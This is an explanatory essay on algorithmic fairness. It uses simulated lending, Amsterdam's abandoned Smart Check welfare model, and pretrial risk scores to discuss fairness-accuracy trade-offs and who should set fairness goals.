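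They simulated 500,000 applicants to test whether approving such people would later benefit the lender. When the lender gave some weight to the group with the higher refusal rate, it lost less on later loans than a lender that ignored fairness. When it tried to equalise the refusal rates, it also turned away more white applicants, and the loss of these customers outweighed the gain. The comparison leaves out the lender's losses on the first round of loans, so it doesn't prove that approving more applicants is profitable overall. It does suggest that lending to more people in one group can serve a bank better than refusing more people in the other.

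### Whether fairness must cost accuracy

A fairness rule can make a model less accurate, as can the noise that protects privacy. If a model is already as accurate as possible, a rule that changes its decisions can reduce its accuracy but cannot improve it. Suppose the lender could foresee every default. It would approve the 60 people in group A and the 30 in group B who would repay. If it had to approve 45 in each group, it would refuse 15 people in group A who would repay and approve 15 in group B who would default.

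The model would also make 30 mistakes if it approved any other number from 30 to 60 in both groups. At 30, it refuses 30 good borrowers in group A. At 60, it lends to 30 people in group B who will default. The accuracy is 85% either way, but the mistakes affect different people and cause different kinds of harm. An engineer therefore can't determine which fair model does the least harm by choosing the most accurate one.

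How much accuracy a model loses when engineers make it fairer also depends on the records used to measure accuracy. Valdrighi and colleagues report that some researchers attribute the trade-off to real differences between groups, while others attribute it to records biased against the disadvantaged group. If the records are biased, the loss may not be real. A model that predicted crime perfectly would look inaccurate when tested against distorted arrest records. Similarly, a model can seem less accurate after engineers make it fairer, even though they have corrected its mistakes.

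The hospital software is a real example of this. A model that predicts illness instead of spending may be worse at predicting spending, but that does not make patients worse off. The trade-off arose partly because the developers had chosen to predict spending.

Accuracy can even improve because people are worse off. In an extreme version of their simulation, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that defaults lowered credit scores and nothing raised them. Lending to more Black applicants then made the group less able to repay later. The lender's accuracy rose because it refused more people who would have defaulted.

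A loss can be real but very small, as Rodolfa and colleagues found in public programmes with limited places. A larger loss is unavoidable if the records are sound, the groups really differ in the outcome and the goal is equal selection rates. In that case, offering group B smaller or cheaper loans may help more than any adjustment to the model.

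## Whether to change the model or the decision around it, and who chooses

A lender that offers smaller loans changes its business without changing its model. Organisations that find bias in a model more often try to fix the model. Amsterdam spent years trying to do this with its welfare checks, and released enough code and data for outsiders to judge the result.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would screen applications in place of the caseworker. Officials wanted it to flag fewer applications, be right more often about those it flagged and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. They expected to save €2.4 million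 a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*.

The developers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. They limited it to 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, age, nationality and postcode. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

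They also had to decide what to equalise. The table shows how the first version treated applicants with and without Dutch nationality, based on figures that Lighthouse Reports obtained from the city. "Wrongly flagged" means the application was flagged but did not warrant an investigation.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
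| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who did not warrant investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three rows suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests a bias against Dutch applicants, because the model was wrong about a larger share of the Dutch applicants it flagged. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted all groups to bear the burden of needless investigations equally. It regarded the last row as a test of efficiency.

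That choice had a drawback. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants warranted investigation. If the city had cut the non-Dutch figure in the second row to 13.7%, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not warrant investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch applicants who did not.

The city tested the first version in May 2022. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also ran the test on its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

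The developers reweighted the training data to correct the model's bias by nationality. Suppose past investigators found serious errors in 60 of 100 non-Western applications and 40 of 100 Western ones. The developers can count each of the 60 as five-sixths of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western applications as one and a quarter cases, which makes 50 of each. They swap these weights for Western applications. The model then learns from records in which both groups make errors equally often. As with the lender's repayment records, this correction helps only if the original records were biased.

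After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged about the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests it also seemed 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the gap in the last row of the table grew, as one would expect from the impossibility theorems. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants also grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model might treat migrant women unfairly even if it treated migrants fairly on average.

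In mid-2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed attention. The bias had also reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

The model probably flagged too many people because its cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the cut-off would have been easy. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though chance may have played a part in a pilot of this size. Published accounts also differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot, which makes the comparison between them and the model less certain. Openresearch.amsterdam,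 the city's research platform, describes the pilot's results as positive on the chosen measures. Lighthouse Reports' less favourable account is more convincing because it gives the results that the city itself calculated for each group.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project's manager had wanted another 12 months to improve it. By the time the pilot ended, the city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to screening applications without the algorithm, and the city had measured their biases but not corrected them.

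### What the welfare recipients had objected to

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, had distrusted the plan since officials presented it in 2021. Its members persuaded the city to use fewer variables and leave out age. In March 2022 they asked the city to end the experiment because it affected "the fundamental rights of citizens". They argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

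The 3% figure understates the share of applications the model was meant to flag, since an application can contain a serious error without being fraudulent. But the council's objection would apply even to an unbiased Smart Check, because it would still have treated every applicant as a possible suspect.

The council's members and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, the constant demand for documents and officials' distrust of people on welfare. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A member of the city council suggested spending the money on staff who could talk to residents in person. The city could not have used error rates to judge whether any of these proposals was better than Smart Check, because error rates only compare ways of flagging applicants.

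### Whether a model can be fair by itself

Computer scientists usually solve a problem by abstraction, leaving out details to get a simpler version. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that this habit makes technical work on fairness ineffective and inaccurate. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) summarises several of the "traps" the paper describes. Developers may model only part of the system that has to be fair, as when Amsterdam's team modelled who gets an investigation but not how investigators behave. They may also reduce a disputed idea to a formula, or overlook the possibility that the best solution involves no technology.

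Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the textbook that contains *Classification*, has since moved away from research on fairness measures. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that fairness is a property of a whole decision-making system, including its staff, its rules and the people it affects, so asking whether the algorithm alone is fair is a category error. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, he argues, courts would still have been using the score to jail people for crimes they had not yet committed, and defendants might still have been unable to understand or challenge it.

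Hiring software is another example. Vendors often advertise that their products have passed a bias audit, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent researchers test whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested a tool that scores video interviews, the same video got a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool like this could treat every group equally and still be useless. Narayanan thinks employers use such tools to hide that they don't know how to choose good workers, which makes fixing the tool's bias "a bandage for a bandage". Employers also use them mainly for low-paid work in shops and call centres, so the burden falls on poorer people, which an audit of a single tool would not reveal.

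Narayanan's criticism applies well to software that doesn't work or serves a doubtful purpose. It applies less well to the hospital software that predicted spending, which had a good purpose but needed a different prediction target.

### Green's proposal

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Ben Green (2022) suggests changing the conditions that make the conflict between fairness measures so troubling. One is that groups differ in the outcome, often as a result of past and present oppression. The other is that an organisation punishes people who score badly or denies them something important. A reformer can therefore try to reduce the inequality that exists before the decision, or reduce what people lose because of the decision.

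American college admissions show the difference. Colleges argue over whether to judge every applicant by the same standard or to favour disadvantaged ones. A government could make that dispute less important by giving Black children better schools, so that fewer of them need special consideration. The government could also make it easier to live comfortably without a degree, so that being rejected does less harm.

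Green asks about algorithms only after choosing a reform. Some American states, for example, use software to clear old criminal records faster, which helps people find work. If a decision neither reflects nor worsens a social hierarchy, he would go back to the ordinary fairness measures.

Green's proposal achieves less than its title suggests. The theorems still apply as long as groups differ and a court has to decide whom to detain. The reforms make the conflict between measures smaller or less harmful, which may matter more than finding a better compromise. Green admits that his approach offers no precise plan, that people will disagree about which inequalities are unjust, and that opponents may block the reforms.

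### Why repair the model anyway

Supporters of technical mitigation can reply that models are easier to examine and change than institutions. An auditor can run a model on thousands of invented applicants in an afternoon, and a correction applies to every later decision. Retraining hundreds of caseworkers takes much longer, and nobody can be sure it worked. Amsterdam discovered its caseworkers' bias only because it was building a model and wanted something to compare it with. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI systems "to a higher standard than human agents".

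Better schools may reduce differences in loan repayment in 20 years, but people applying for loans now also need protection from biased models. Some critics fear that small repairs make deeper reform less likely. Narayanan takes this concern seriously but concedes that it is hard to test. He also credits fairness campaigners with getting some companies and governments to fix or withdraw biased systems.

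Amsterdam's experience weakens the claim that models are easy to repair. The developers changed the weights without much trouble, but the improvement disappeared when they used the model on new applicants. An organisation that relies on a technical repair has to keep testing it after release.

Some critics would reject certain systems however well they performed. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), a review that compares software engineering with the humanities and social sciences, found seven studies arguing that some technologies, such as surveillance systems, cannot be made fair. People who hold this view may consider a successful repair worse than a failed one because it keeps the system in use.

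### Two ways to get defendants to court

Pretrial release is a good test of the two approaches. An American judge may jail a defendant before trial because the defendant might miss a court date or commit another crime. Suppose a court considers only the risk of missed dates and has 1,000 defendants in each of two groups. If released, 300 defendants in group A and 150 in group B would miss their hearings.

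The court can detain the 350 defendants with the highest risk scores. An engineer can adjust the score so that the court jails the same share of reliable defendants in each group. Or the court can release everyone and send them reminders. In New York City, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) found that clearer summons forms and text message reminders reduced missed court dates by 13% to 21% among people accused of low-level offences. The table assumes a 20% reduction.

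| | Jailed | Jailed, would have attended (group A) | Jailed, would have attended (group B) | Missed hearings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 350 | 125 of 700 (18%) | 50 of 850 (6%) | 275 |
| Adjusted score | 350 | 82 of 700 (12%) | 100 of 850 (12%) | 282 |
| Reminders, everyone released | 0 | 0 | 0 | 360 |

The adjustment makes the false positive rates equal, but the court still jails 350 people, including slightly more who would have attended their hearings. Reminders keep all 350 out of jail but lead to 85 more missed hearings than the original score. They also narrow the gap between the groups from 15 percentage points to 12, without treating anyone differently. Whether reminders are better depends on how many missed hearings justify jailing someone. For minor offences, a missed hearing usually just delays the court, while a defendant jailed for a few weeks can lose their job.

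Free transport could help defendants who can't get to court, and the court could use the risk score to decide who needs a lift or a phone call. High-risk people would then get help instead of punishment, and anyone wrongly flagged as high-risk would get an unnecessary phone call.

Reminders do much less to reduce the risk of new crimes, so the case for better scores is stronger there. A simulation that Narayanan cites estimated that algorithmic predictions could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime, while narrowing racial disparities. But the simulation assumes that judges follow the predictions. When Kentucky introduced a risk score, white defendants gained more than Black defendants. Judges in the same county increased releases by similar amounts for both groups, but judges in mostly white rural counties became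 more lenient than judges in mixed urban ones, a cause that adjusting the score would not have addressed.

A court can also consider detention in fewer cases. Green reports that several places stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without seeing more reoffending. Judges still need some way to estimate risk for the smaller group of defendants accused of serious violence. Accurate and fair scores are most useful for these defendants.

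### Who should set the goal

Developers often choose the fairness measure because they are the first to need one. They know what each measure does, but they have no special authority to decide how much a needless investigation matters compared with a missed error. Narayanan warns that they may choose a measure because it is technically convenient.

The organisation that uses the system knows the work better and has to answer for the results, but it may prefer a goal that protects its budget or reputation. In Amsterdam, officials chose the measure. Elected council members learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, complained that the many protocols had obscured larger questions, such as what the city thought of profiling its residents.

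Narayanan thinks these choices belong to democratic politics. He gives the example of Amazon, which in 2016 used data on costs and efficiency to decide where to offer free same-day delivery. White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a neighbourhood that qualified. A fairness formula can support almost any view of how far Amazon should correct for this. But Narayanan argues that a policy the public rejects will meet fierce resistance, however good the philosophy behind it.

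Politicians will find it hard to choose a goal in the abstract. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials discover what they value by comparing actual policies. Few people know how much they value liberty compared with safety until they see how much of one a particular policy would give up for the other. So a council could learn more from a table like the one above than from a debate about equalized odds. The table should include at least one option that doesn't use a model.

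### What the public considers fair

Politicians won't find a simple answer in research on public opinion. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) asked people to compare algorithms that predicted crime or skin cancer, and found that demographic parity most closely matched what participants considered fair, even after the researchers explained more complicated measures. Saxena and colleagues (2019) asked people how to divide money between two loan applicants with different repayment rates. Participants tended to prefer dividing it in proportion to those rates rather than equally. They also showed some support for affirmative action when they knew the applicants' race.

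The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the researchers asked about different decisions and offered different choices. They do suggest that people don't apply the same formula to every decision. Agreeing with a principle in an experiment is also easier than accepting its consequences. Narayanan cites polling that shows redistributive policies remain broadly unpopular in the United States, which limits how far companies and governments can go in correcting for past injustice.

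It may be more useful to ask people about concrete harms. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents considered even short periods in jail so bad that Stevenson and Mayson concluded no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention. But respondents were weighing harms to themselves, and they might choose differently if the person in jail were a stranger, which is closer to the choice that voters and judges make.

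### The Stanford meeting and the courts

Courts can stop a majority from choosing a goal at a minority's expense, but they may also forbid some ways of helping that minority. In March 2026, law professors from George Washington, Harvard and Stanford held a private two-day meeting of AI researchers, technology companies and civil rights lawyers on how discrimination law should apply to AI. They reported no joint conclusion. Stanford Law School's *A Square Peg, a Round Hole, and the Future of Antidiscrimination Law* describes a recurring worry that the law focuses on a person's motive, while an AI system's bias may come from its data, its training or the way an organisation uses it.

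Two Stanford professors who took part suggested different responses. Julian Nyarko favours audits that test how a system treats similar people, but accepts that they can't settle what fairness should mean. Nathaniel Persily wants civil rights lawyers "in the room" while engineers build a system, since a lawsuit comes only after the harm. This would bring legal knowledge into the choice of goal, but companies would still make that choice.

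The organisers later published their own views in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026). They fear that the Supreme Court will prevent organisations from fixing racial gaps even voluntarily. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided in April 2026, the Court sharply limited when the Voting Rights Act can justify drawing electoral districts with race in mind. *Callais* did not concern hiring, but Banks and colleagues think the same reasoning could reach an employer that finds a racial gap in its hiring model and retrains the model on reweighted data, much as Amsterdam did for nationality. Pauline Kim, one of the law professors who replied to the Office of Legal Counsel, has argued that this kind of correction does not classify anyone by race and should be lawful.

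Courts can reject an unlawful goal, but even a sympathetic court would have trouble choosing among lawful fairness measures. Banks and colleagues point out that disparate impact law offers little guidance when reducing one disparity increases another, or when a more accurate model produces a larger disparity.

### The people affected

Green wants disadvantaged communities to have a significant voice, because they are often better at recognising how an institution keeps them at a disadvantage. The case of Amsterdam's Participation Council supports his view. Its members doubted from the start that the model would be fair, and they objected to the whole project for a reason that bias tests could not have detected.

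But affected people may disagree. One welfare recipient may resent investigations, while another worries that fraud will turn taxpayers against welfare. Future applicants also have an interest, and nobody has elected a committee to speak for them. These are reasons to let affected people set the agenda early and publish their objections, while leaving the final decision to an elected body that must answer those objections in public.

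In February 2024, Amsterdam withdrew the rules behind its Participation Council, saying the system was not working properly (City of Amsterdam, 2024). The city's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025) reserves at least six of a maximum of 12 seats on a newer advisory council for welfare clients or their representatives. More seats would not have stopped Smart Check in 2022, when the old council clearly opposed the project and the city went ahead anyway. The new council will have more influence if officials consult it before they decide to build a model, and if they have to explain to elected politicians why they rejected its advice.
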